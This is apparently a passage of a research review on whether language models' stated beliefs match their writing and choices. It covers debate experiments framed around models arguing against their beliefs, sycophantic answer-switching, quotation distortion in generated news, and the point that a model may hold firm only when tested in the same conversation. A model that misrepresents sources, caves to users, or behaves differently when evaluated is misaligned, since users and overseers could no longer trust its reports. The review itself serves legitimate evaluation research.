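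If the second model's ratings predicted the articles just as well as the first model's, the researcher would learn that she could have got the same information without the self-report. She could not conclude that beliefs have no effect on the writing. Two drivers who both think a bridge is unsafe will both take a longer route. Either driver's opinion predicts the other's route, but each takes the detour because of their own belief. Similarly, two models could both believe that rent caps help tenants, and that belief could shape what each one writes.

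Even if a model's own report predicted its writing clearly better than the other model's report did, that would not establish a belief either. Training could have separately produced the same unusual habit in the model's reports and in its writing. Claims on which the two models disagree would help rule out general agreement as the explanation, but there won't be many, because the models' ratings have a correlation of 0.95.

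### Correlations across claims and across models

The 0.90 is a correlation across claims within one model. The correlation across models can be negative, even in the same data. Suppose three models rate free school meals at 5, 6 and 7, and their articles on them score +3, +2 and +1. They rate a tax on bread at 1, 2 and 3, and their articles on it score −1, −2 and −3. Each model rates school meals higher than the tax and writes about them more favorably, so the correlation across claims is positive for every model. But on either claim alone, the model with the highest rating writes the least favorable article, and the correlation across models is −1.

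General agreement can produce a high correlation across claims but not across models, because a correlation across models is calculated for a single claim. A correlation across models can instead reflect differences in how models answer questionnaires of any kind. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. That component partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. Two models from the same company can score very differently on it, as GPT-5.4 (1.42) and GPT-5.4-Pro (−10.34) did. Models that appear to differ in empathy may therefore differ mostly in whether they claim to have an inner life.

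Kocielnik and colleagues use neither design. They keep the model and the task the same and correlate self-report with behavior across 54 conditions, which combine 27 settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) with two versions of the self-report. Their coefficients show whether a model's self-report and behavior shift together, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.90 in the invented study.

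A researcher with several models can combine the first two designs. For each claim, she subtracts the average rating of all the models from each model's rating, and does the same with the stance scores. The correlation between the remainders shows whether models that rate rent control higher than the others do also tend to write about it more favorably. Agreement among the models can't produce this correlation. If she also subtracts each model's own averages, she removes any overall tendency of a model to give high numbers.

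### Reliability and validity

Researchers often word a question several ways and average the answers. This improves reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements agree. If six questions each have a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula, which Westfall and Yarkoni use, gives their average a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

Validity is whether the scale measures what the researcher wants to measure. Averaging cancels only what differs between the paraphrases, so if all six wordings prompt the same sympathetic language about tenants, the average will contain it too. In the shared-cause formula, averaging raises *a* but doesn't change *Z*. With *b* at 0.95, going from one question to six would raise the expected correlation with the articles from 0.60 to 0.85, whether *Z* is a belief or a tendency to use certain words. Reliability can be high even when validity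 is low. In Contreras's study, the questionnaire's scales had reliabilities of 0.93 or more, but the models' self-ratings correlated on average at only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior.

Pairing each claim with its opposite exposes contradictory answers. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge pairs of claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a researcher can see this without an answer key. But a model that accepts only the false claim is as consistent as one that accepts only the true claim, so this check doesn't detect its error. Similarly, if a researcher asked a model whether the government should cap rents and whether it should leave them alone, the answers would reveal a habit of agreeing with everything, but not a consistent lean toward one side.

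A more thorough method comes from psychology. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as regions on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Agreement among a model's answers to six paraphrases of one question is close to the reliability end. Agreement between a rating and an article is closer to the validity end, though the same weights produce both the rating and the article.

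To build Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a researcher measures several traits by each of several methods and lists all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when the different traits are measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be much the same for every method.

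Data often fail these tests. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The low second correlation suggests that much of the 0.74 came from how the classmates gave ratings, though anyone who had looked only at the ratings might have concluded that polite children are honest.

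Suppose a researcher measures two traits, support for rent control and support for nuclear power, in 40 language models, using two methods, ratings and articles. The ratings of rent control correlate at 0.50 with the articles on rent control, but at 0.70 with the ratings of nuclear power. Unless the two opinions are themselves correlated, this suggests that the ratings vary largely because the models use the rating scale differently. A researcher who studied only rent control would see only the 0.50, and might take it as good evidence of a belief.

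*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ran a related check on 37 models that answered four questionnaires about work. For each pair of subscales, it calculated the ratio of the correlation between items from different subscales to the correlation between items from the same subscale. When this ratio exceeds 0.85, researchers usually conclude that the two subscales don't measure separate things. On average, 67% of the pairs exceeded that threshold.

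Campbell and Fiske also point out that the difference between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. A tendency to agree is a nuisance to someone measuring political opinions, but it is the trait of interest to someone studying agreement. So if a liking for tenant-friendly language explains the 0.90 correlation, the researcher can't dismiss it as an artifact until she says which belief she was trying to measure.

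### From prediction to explanation

Wang sets a similar standard for using a language model to explain people's decisions, and it also applies to explaining what models write. Wang distinguishes three achievements that need increasingly strong evidence. A system that forecasts choices well has achieved prediction. If it also gives plausible reasons, it has produced rationales. Explanation requires "source tracking", which means evidence that the reasons correspond to whatever produced the choice. Some systems forecast more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. Wang considers this the strongest evidence short of explanation, but text can improve a forecast without describing how anyone decided.

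In the hypothetical study, the correlation of 0.90 shows that the model's stated beliefs predict what it writes. If the model adds that it favored rent control because tenants need protection, it has given a rationale. To claim that the beliefs explain the writing, the researcher would have to specify what the explanation refers to, show that it succeeds where weaker accounts fail, choose evidence that suits it, and limit her conclusion to the cases she has tested.

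Wang illustrates this with people choosing between gambles. A rationale that mentions loss aversion may fit someone's choices, but so may a general dislike of risk. To separate the two, an experimenter can change the reference point from which people count their losses. In the rent control case, the researcher might want to separate a belief that caps keep rents down from a general sympathy with tenants. She could ask the model for an article on a plan to help tenants by letting developers build more homes, without capping rents. Sympathy with tenants would predict a favorable article, whereas the belief about caps wouldn't predict anything in particular.

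*Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) argues that a report about an internal state should also stay the same when a researcher changes only the surrounding prompt, and that the report's accuracy isn't informative until it passes this test. The full paper, *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), explains why. For any pattern of reports that a model with real access to its internal states would give, one can construct a system that gives exactly the same reports by following the prompt alone. Accurate answers to a fixed set of prompts therefore can't show which kind of system a researcher is studying.

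The paper's experiments used three small open models. For joy, anger, fear and calm, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity and recorded the model's answers when they steered it by adding that direction. They then asked the unsteered model to predict how it would answer if steered towards one emotion, after showing it answers it had given when steered towards another. For example, when they showed it anger answers and asked it to predict calm ones, they scored the prediction by the number of words it shared with the anger answers minus the number it shared with the calm ones, on a scale from −1 to +1.

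Without the misleading examples, the scores were between −0.012 and −0.025, so the predictions leaned slightly towards the right state. With the examples, the scores rose to between 0.030 and 0.114, although the question still named the same state. When the model first had to identify correctly which state the examples came from, the lean towards the wrong state almost disappeared. These shifts are small. The largest, in Meta's Llama, was about 14% of the score that the steered answers received. They also concern hypothetical emotional states, which are very different from opinions about rents.

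The equivalent check in the invented study is to put a few ratings of unrelated policies before the question and see whether the 6 for rent control changes. If adding some 2s lowers it to 4, the rating depends on the prompt as well as on anything the model believes. The added text must not contain evidence about rents, since anyone with a real belief might reasonably change it in response. A rating that stays at 6 passes the test, but a model would also pass if its training had taught it to give tenant-friendly answers on questionnaires and had separately shaped its articles.

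## How closely do stated beliefs match what models write, and who scores the match?

Researchers who compare real models' stated positions with their writing have found everything from a near-perfect match to almost none. Much of the difference comes from the setup, such as whether the model could choose a side and whether it gave its opinion before or after writing. The results also depend on who judged the texts.

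### Do models argue better for what they believe?

One proposal for supervising advanced AI is to have two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments on such debates use questions with known answers and treat whichever model defends the wrong answer as the liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) objected in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that a debater is lying only if it believes its claim is false, so they measured the debaters' beliefs first.

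The researchers put 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model had been inconsistent, which left 145. This procedure ensures that the answers are consistent, but not that they reflect what the model believes, and the researchers themselves call the method "relatively weak".

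Each model then chose which side to defend. When the prompt did not describe the judge, the models rarely departed from their stated side. When it described a judge with opposing views, they often switched. The position a model argues in writing can therefore depend heavily on the task. The switching doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs, since the prompt had told them to win the judge over, and a person with firm opinions might also switch sides to win a debate.

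In the debates, each model argued both sides of every question, in three turns of about 200 words. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winning answer. All four debaters did better when they defended the side they had stated as their own.

This result is weaker evidence for an effect of belief than it looks, because some sides are easier to defend than others. One question asks whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. Most models will presumably answer no, and most debaters will find "no" easier to argue, whatever they believe. The judge, Haiku, may also have favored one answer. In one debate format it gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same answer, whereas coin tosses would produce about 58%. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' views, they would win more often on their own side without arguing any better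 for it. Having every model argue both sides is fair to the models, but it doesn't remove the popular side's advantage. A better test would use questions on which two debaters disagree. If each did better on its own side in front of the same judge, the strength of the side couldn't be the reason.

A different scorer, GPT-5-chat, produced a result that seems to point the other way. It compared pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for the model's stated belief and one against, with no label showing which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and tends to produce longer and more elaborate stories, though they are unsure how far this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that defending an unpopular answer requires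 more evidence and means dealing with more objections.

The two results are compatible because Haiku judged which answer was right, while GPT-5-chat compared how well the arguments were made. People also often admire an argument but reject its conclusion. A researcher who used only one scorer could easily have misjudged whether models write better when they believe what they write.

### From stated preferences to news articles

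In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) let the models decide which way their texts would lean, whereas the researchers in the debate study assigned each model a side. They first had each of seven models choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements on 31 political topics, mostly American ones. The 1,116 comparisons varied the wording and the order. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement 98% of the time. Mistral Small, at 49%, was the only model without a clear preference.

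Each model then wrote 1,550 news articles, 10,850 in total. For every article, the prompt supplied ten interview statements, of which one, three, five, seven or nine came from left-leaning speakers. It described the model as a journalist with no duty to be neutral and instructed it to quote the speakers without distorting their meaning.

The models' articles leaned left much less consistently than their preferences did. GPT-4o almost always chose the left-leaning statement, but 47% of its articles leaned right. GPT-3.5 preferred the left-leaning statement 92% of the time, but only 51% of its articles leaned left, while 37% leaned right. This is partly because left-leaning and right-leaning speakers were equally common across the five mixtures, so a model that always followed the majority would write about as many articles for each side.

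Yoo and Shin therefore looked separately at articles in which one side was outnumbered. They took the share of left-leaning articles when left-leaning speakers were in the minority, and subtracted the share of right-leaning articles when right-leaning speakers were in the minority. A score of zero means the articles leaned toward the minority equally often in both cases, and a positive score means they did so more often when the minority was left-leaning.

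| Model | Chose the left-leaning statement | Minority score | Neutral articles when speakers were evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | −0.008 | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 95% | 0.254 | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 0.161 | 16.5% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 0.063 | 23.9% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 0.071 | 8.1% |

GPT-4o had the strongest stated preference but treated the two minorities alike, while Mistral Small had no stated preference and still slightly favored the left. Across the models, the first two columns correlate at about 0.26, which is compatible with no relationship because there are only five models. Within a single model, the topics with the strongest stated preferences might still have the most slanted articles, and a comparison across the 31 topics would test that.

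DeepSeek's preference agrees with its writing, including in its quotations. All seven models reversed what a speaker had said in 33% to 38% of quotations, despite the instruction not to. These reversals made a right-leaning speaker sound left-leaning in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 52% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's errors went almost equally in both directions.

GPT-4o also scored the articles, including its own. Yoo and Shin first compared its labels with those of two people on 150 articles, and the three scorers disagreed on only 7 of 450 judgments. But all 150 articles were about immigration and written by Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o labels its own articles the way people would. GPT-3.5 also had a second role, rewriting the statements that the researchers used in both parts of the study.

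### When a model judges its own articles

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own writing throughout. Seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on 1,000 political topics, and a socialist and a capitalist article on 1,048 economic headlines. Each model then read its own two articles on a subject, in random order and without the prompts behind them, and picked the one it preferred. The researchers interpreted a consistent preference as an ideological leaning.

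On political topics, all seven models preferred the Democratic article more often than the Republican one, from 52% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. On economic topics, Qwen preferred the socialist article 67% of the time, while Command R preferred the capitalist one 55% of the time.

Kennedy and colleagues used the model that wrote the articles as the judge because slant in news is subtle, human readers are expensive and have politics of their own, and classifiers trained on labeled news can miss nuances. They argue that a model's choices among its own articles reveal its biases directly, without an outsider having to interpret them.

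But the method only replaces an outsider's interpretation with the model's own, so the measurement is circular. Phi-4's 76% may mean that it leans Democratic, or that it prefers good writing and writes better Democratic articles than Republican ones, perhaps because it learned from better examples. The paper acknowledges another possibility, that one side's articles merely appear less biased to the model, but does not pursue it.

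One of the paper's results suggests that the preferences depend partly on the articles. When the researchers put the slant in the system prompt ("You are a Democratic journalist") instead of the user's request, Phi-4 and GLM, a Chinese model, chose much more evenly between their Democratic and Republican articles. Each was still judging its own work and answering the same question. Moving the slant shouldn't have affected the choice so much if a fixed political leaning were the only influence on it.

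A crossed design, in which each of the seven models judges the articles of all seven, could separate the explanations. If Phi-4 preferred Democratic articles no matter which model wrote them, the preference would come from how Phi-4 judges articles. If all the models preferred Phi-4's Democratic articles to its Republican ones, Phi-4 would probably be better at writing the Democratic ones. If Phi-4 preferred Democratic articles only among its own, the result would depend on Phi-4 judging its own articles.

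The researchers had ten people check whether the articles had the slant the prompt requested. These annotators labeled 500 economic articles as socialist, capitalist or neutral, with giveaway words such as "socialism" blanked out. Their labels matched the requested slant 75% of the time, ranging from 63% for Google's Gemma to 87% for Phi-4, so the models had mostly followed their instructions. But the check didn't cover the political articles, where the models' preferences were most consistent, and it doesn't explain why a model prefers one article to another.

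Another check supports the authors' interpretation somewhat better. Judged against the human labels, the models correctly identified the neutral article in a set of three 68% to 85% of the time. GLM was right 78% of the time, but when asked for its favorite of three economic articles, it chose the neutral one only 27% of the time and the socialist one 45% of the time. A simple failure to notice slant therefore doesn't explain its preference.

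These preferences can't explain the articles, even if they are real leanings, because the prompts determined which side each article took. Kennedy and colleagues therefore can't compare the stated preferences with a stance that a model chose freely in its writing.

### Do models score their own text differently?

Many researchers who simulate survey respondents with a language model have the model answer in words and then convert its own answer into a number. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) compares this to asking students to grade their own exams and tests whether self-rating biases the scores.

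The test needed a scorer that works differently from a chatbot, so Vera Pichardo used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method compares an answer with five reference texts, one for each point on the scale. For satisfaction, they range from "Terrible", with a description of things going wrong, to "Excellent", with a description of everything going smoothly. The more closely an answer resembles a reference text, the more weight that point gets. The rating is the weighted average of the five points, rounded to a whole number.

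Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the embedding method first scored 69 answers that people had written on subjects such as satisfaction, trust and value for money. Each answer had a known rating, which Claude matched exactly for 87% of the answers and the embedding method for 65%. Claude then wrote 345 answers, each meant to express a particular rating, and both methods scored those. Claude's accuracy fell to 73% and the embedding method's to 50%.

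This counts against a simple version of the worry about self-rating. If Claude understood its own text especially well, or read into it the rating it had meant to express, its accuracy should have held up better than the independent method's. Results from a third scorer, GPT-4o, also count against this worry. GPT-4o rated 83% of the human answers correctly and 75% of Claude's, so it was slightly more accurate than Claude on Claude's own text. Claude also rated its own answers slightly too low on average, by 0.23 points.

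The experiment doesn't show that a second language model is an independent scorer, though. GPT-4o and Claude gave identical ratings to 86% of Claude's answers, and the variance of their errors was about a quarter of the embedding method's. Vera Pichardo regards this as a general property of ratings by language models. Some of the agreement reflects accuracy, because neither model was ever off by more than one point and the embedding method sometimes was. But models that read text so similarly could also misread it in the same way, and switching to another company's model as judge might not reveal the mistake.

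Vera Pichardo tested only whether a model can fairly score a finished text it wrote, and the experiment didn't involve beliefs. The prompt told Claude which rating to express, and that rating counted as the correct answer, so nobody knows how human readers would have rated the text. Product surveys are also less political than the 20 policy claims in the other study, where the same leaning may shape both the ratings and the articles. A judge that shares an article's slant may mistake it for neutrality, whichever model wrote the article.

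Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, go further and argue that better models can't fix the problem, because one model's verdict on another's claim adds no new observation of the world. This objection is reasonable if the judge has to say whether rents fell after a city capped them, but weaker if it only has to say which side an article takes. In that case the judge can read the article itself, and so can anyone who doubts the verdict.

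The evidence that models favor their own writing mostly concerns which of two texts is *better*, rather than how closely a text matches a stated belief. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text, and they linked such recognition to a tendency to rate one's own text more highly. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues tested 21 models on 250 prompts, ranging from summaries to code. They showed a model two texts, one of them its own, and asked either which it had written or which was better. The models that identified their own text more accurately also preferred it more often. Depending on the type of text, one measure accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other.

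Much of this apparent recognition seems to be guessing based on quality. Models did very well when the other text came from a weaker model and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one, as would happen if they picked whichever text seemed better as their own. Some recognition is probably real, since 21 of 23 model configurations had estimated accuracies above chance against equally strong rivals in the most favorable format. After St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognize their own text, the rate at which the models preferred it in pairs rose by a median of 25 percentage points. But the prompts about authorship and quality were nearly identical, so the training may have partly taught the models to give the same answer to both.

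A model's preference for its own text would distort the studies of stated beliefs less than one might expect, because Kennedy's models each chose between two of their own articles, and GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same author. GPT-4o classified the direction of news articles rather than their quality. A leaning shared by the writer and the judge is a greater danger. Contreras found that self-ratings agree better with model judges than with human readers, which suggests that this danger may be real.

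### A near-perfect match without a prior belief

A judge can find a very close match between a number and a text even if the model had no view of the subject beforehand. *Belief Engine*, for example, assigned GPT-4o-mini 21 positions, from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully for), on each of ten propositions, such as "We should subsidize journalism". The model wrote three texts for each position, 630 in all, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them without seeing the assigned positions. The average score of each set of three texts correlated with the assigned position at 0.96 overall and at least 0.93 for every proposition.

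GPT-4o-mini can't have believed all 21 positions on subsidies for journalism. The instruction, which the researchers wrote, is *Z* in the formula for a shared cause. A prompt alone can therefore produce a correlation at least as high as the 0.90 in the invented study. If the wording of the 20 requests hinted at a side, the articles could follow those hints closely even if no belief influenced them.

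The experiment also shows that a model judge can identify a clearly expressed stance almost perfectly. No human readers took part, so accuracy here means agreement with the stance the instruction requested. If another study finds a weak match between ratings and articles, the cause isn't necessarily a noisy judge.

But 0.96 is a fair benchmark only for stances spread across the whole scale. A model that isn't told what stance to take may write cautiously about everything. Suppose its articles express stances only between 0 and +0.4, and the judge's scores scatter around the line as much as they did in *Belief Engine*. The correlation would then fall to about 0.62, even though the texts followed the stances just as closely. A researcher who found 0.62 for freely written articles and 0.96 for instructed ones couldn't infer from the correlations alone that beliefs guide a model's writing less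 closely than instructions do. She would also need to compare the slopes and the scatter.

### Reports that come after the writing

In all these studies, a belief or an instruction was supposed to come before the text. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reversed the order, using a procedure from psychology called induced compliance. The experimenter gently nudges people to argue for a position they privately reject, then checks whether their opinion has changed (*Can AI be as irrational as we are*, Harvard Gazette, 2025).

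In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose a side but that one side would be more useful. In the same conversation, they then announced an unrelated task, asked GPT-4o to disregard the essay and had it rate Putin on four questions. Compared with the average rating after the statistics essays, the average was 2.2 standard deviations higher after favorable essays and 1.8 lower after critical ones.

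A second experiment, with 900 conversations, compared this supposed choice with an order. The ratings after favorable and critical essays were 3.2 standard deviations apart when the prompt gave an order and 4.2 when it offered a choice. The researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't account for the larger gap. They concluded that GPT-4o shows "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", because people's opinions also shift more after a free choice.

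Psychologists have two well-known explanations for such shifts in people. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by changing what they believe. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory doesn't require discomfort. Bem proposed that people often infer what they think from what they do, much as an onlooker would. A man who isn't sure whether he likes jazz may notice how often he plays it and conclude that he does. Choice matters in Bem's theory because behavior that someone else ordered reveals little about the person. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, people's tendency to act like their avatars, notes that researchers came to accept both theories. Bem's seems to fit vague attitudes better, and Festinger's fits clear conflicts between belief and action.

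Like Bem's onlooker, GPT-4o can use the essay as evidence of what "its" opinion is, because the essay is still in its context when it rates Putin. But self-perception theory also requires the essay to count as the model's own act. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested this by repeating the first experiment in three versions. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user supplied it in others. The ratings moved towards the essay's side in both cases, which suggests that any one-sided text about Putin in the context will shift them.

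Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choices and orders, so their experiments don't explain why a supposed choice made the shift larger. They point out that small changes in a prompt can have large and arbitrary effects on a model's output, and the two prompts were worded differently. A researcher could test whether incidental wording caused the difference by phrasing both the choice and the order in many ways. If the choices consistently produced larger shifts, that explanation would be less plausible.

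On any of these accounts, the ratings came after the essays and partly because of them, so they can't explain why GPT-4o wrote what it did. The request decided which side each essay took. But the ratings still matched the essays closely. When GPT-4o had a supposed choice, the gap of 4.2 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of 0.90 between the side of the essay and the rating, the same as in the invented study. Someone who saw only the essays and the ratings could easily conclude that GPT-4o praised Putin because it admired him.

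The essays on statistics give a better idea of GPT-4o's opinion before it wrote anything about Putin. In the first experiment, the ratings after these essays were almost exactly halfway between the ratings in the other two groups. GPT-4o's prior opinion would have been the same whichever side it was about to take, so no one could have used that opinion to predict which essay GPT-4o would write.

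## Do stated beliefs predict choices made in a separate conversation?

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin matched its essays because the essays were still in the conversation when it gave the ratings. A researcher can rule out this kind of influence by asking for the report in one conversation and observing the behavior in another. Any remaining match must come from chance or from one of the sources described earlier: a single belief behind both the report and the behavior, two separately learned habits, a view that nearly every model holds, or similar wording in the two prompts.

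Many studies with separate conversations measure choices, such as placing a bet or recommending a course of action. Choices are easier to score than the slant of an article, so a leaning shared by the writer and the judge distorts the results less. They also allow a stricter test, because a stated probability combined with known payoffs implies one particular choice.

### Attitudes and behavior in people

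Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere described traveling around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused them, although prejudice against Chinese people was widespread and LaPiere had expected many refusals. Six months later, he wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92% said no.

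Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, repeat an objection to LaPiere's study: the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. Language models largely avoid this problem, since the same weights produce the report and the choice. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have commonly misread LaPiere. They take a "true" attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, much as Ryle took a belief to be. On their reading, the businesses acted on their attitudes, and the questionnaire failed to measure those attitudes.

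In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed at least 45 studies comparing people's attitudes with their behavior and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do. People who doubt that a language model has a belief state make much the same argument.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, offered a less drastic explanation. They found strong correlations between attitudes and behavior only in studies where both concerned the same action towards the same target. The full version of this idea, the principle of compatibility, also requires the context and time to match. LaPiere's letter asked about Chinese guests in general, but the staff had to decide whether to turn away one neat, smiling couple in front of them.

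A researcher can improve compatibility by asking a more specific question. In one study described by Ajzen and colleagues, pregnant women's attitudes to breastfeeding their own babies correlated at 0.67 with how they later fed them. The researcher can also measure behavior more broadly. General attitudes to religion predicted single religious acts poorly, but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total across 100 such acts. But in both studies participants reported their own behavior, so a wish to appear consistent may have raised the correlations.

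Compatibility also makes behavior harder to explain, because the question that best predicts a behavior may be poor evidence of what causes it. In the invented study of policy claims, a model's agreement that "the government should cap rents" is a fairly general attitude. The researcher would probably predict its advice better by asking whether it would include a rent cap in a plan for tenants in an expensive city. But that question is almost the same task as writing the plan, so a habit of approving of rent caps would produce the match just as well as a belief about their effects. Campbell and Fiske wanted validity tests to use very different methods for this reason.

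### Broad traits and specific intentions

Kocielnik and colleagues applied the principle of compatibility to 11 language models by comparing a Big Five personality questionnaire with one based on Ajzen's theory of planned behavior. In this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The Big Five items were general, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the planned-behavior items named the task, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely correlate with it above 0.20.

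The models did four tasks. In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried rewards and others penalties. In the sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma, read someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again, and the researchers counted how often the models changed their answers. In the honesty task, they answered factual questions, rated their confidence and then rated it again on review. The last task was a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily someone links social groups with stereotypes.

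When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the specific items predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the first three tasks. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 or 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. The table gives the correlations between self-report and behavior in both designs. Its last two columns give the correlations between the two designs, one for self-reports and one for behavior.

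| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The last two columns help explain why the link for sycophancy disappeared. The models described themselves similarly in both designs but behaved differently once the questionnaire was gone. Each questionnaire came in two versions that described different policies, in this case relying on one's own judgment or deferring when uncertain. Models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated, without being asked to. The questionnaire could therefore shape both the self-report and the later switching in a single conversation, but it could not affect switching in a new one. The sycophancy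 task is especially exposed to this effect because it measures how easily the surrounding text sways a model, and in a single conversation that text includes the questionnaire.

This matters for safety testing. If a developer asks a model whether it will stand its ground and then tests it in the same conversation, it may do so. The same model could still give way to a user who hasn't asked it that question first.

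The link for honesty mostly held in separate conversations, which suggests that a model's confidence ratings depend less on what it has just read. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional because the two honesty policies are not opposites, so they could not run one of their checks. The link for the card game was weak in both designs. Experiments that steer risk-taking from inside the model, discussed later, test it more directly.

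The stable negative correlation for implicit bias may partly come from the scoring. The researchers adjusted the sign of the behavior score to match the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model shows a bias of 0.5 in every run. It rates its intention to categorize people without bias at 6, and its intention to categorize them quickly and intuitively at 3. After the adjustment, the 6 is paired with a score of −0.5 and the 3 with +0.5. The correlation is then −1, even though the behavior never changed. The paper reports that the negative correlation also appeared in an analysis of the differences between the two versions, so the scoring may not fully explain it.

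The models behind these averages also differed widely. Of the 11, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. Claude's link went from 0.75 within a single conversation to 0.65 across separate ones, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The largest Qwen model's link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A researcher who had tested Qwen only within single conversations would have ranked its self-reports among the most trustworthy.

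Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions in place of changes in temperature and random seed, because those changes might not give a model any lasting identity for its reports to describe. The characters made self-reports more stable in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't restore a missing link between self-reports and behavior in any model. On honesty, they weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving a chatbot a bold or cautious character may therefore change how it describes itself more than how it acts.

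A correlation near zero in this design doesn't always mean that a self-report is wrong. If a model reports under every setting that it will stand its ground, and nearly always does, its report is accurate, but the correlation can't show this because neither number varies. Kocielnik and colleagues also report that differences *between* models in self-report went with differences in behavior, and they suggest using self-reports to choose among models. Two larger studies that compared models directly give less reason to do so.

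### Comparisons across 25 models

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested whether models give the kind of advice they claim to give. They took statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as statements about advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person do so. They turned 155 such statements into 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

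Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements and separately gave advice on each scenario 20 times in its own words. Another model matched each answer to one of the two actions, and its matches agreed with the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked. Ten people also chose an action for every scenario, and the researchers compared self-reports with advice only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of the people agreed. A model that values empathy might reasonably advise against an empathetic action that almost everyone considers harmful, and that shouldn't count against its self-report.

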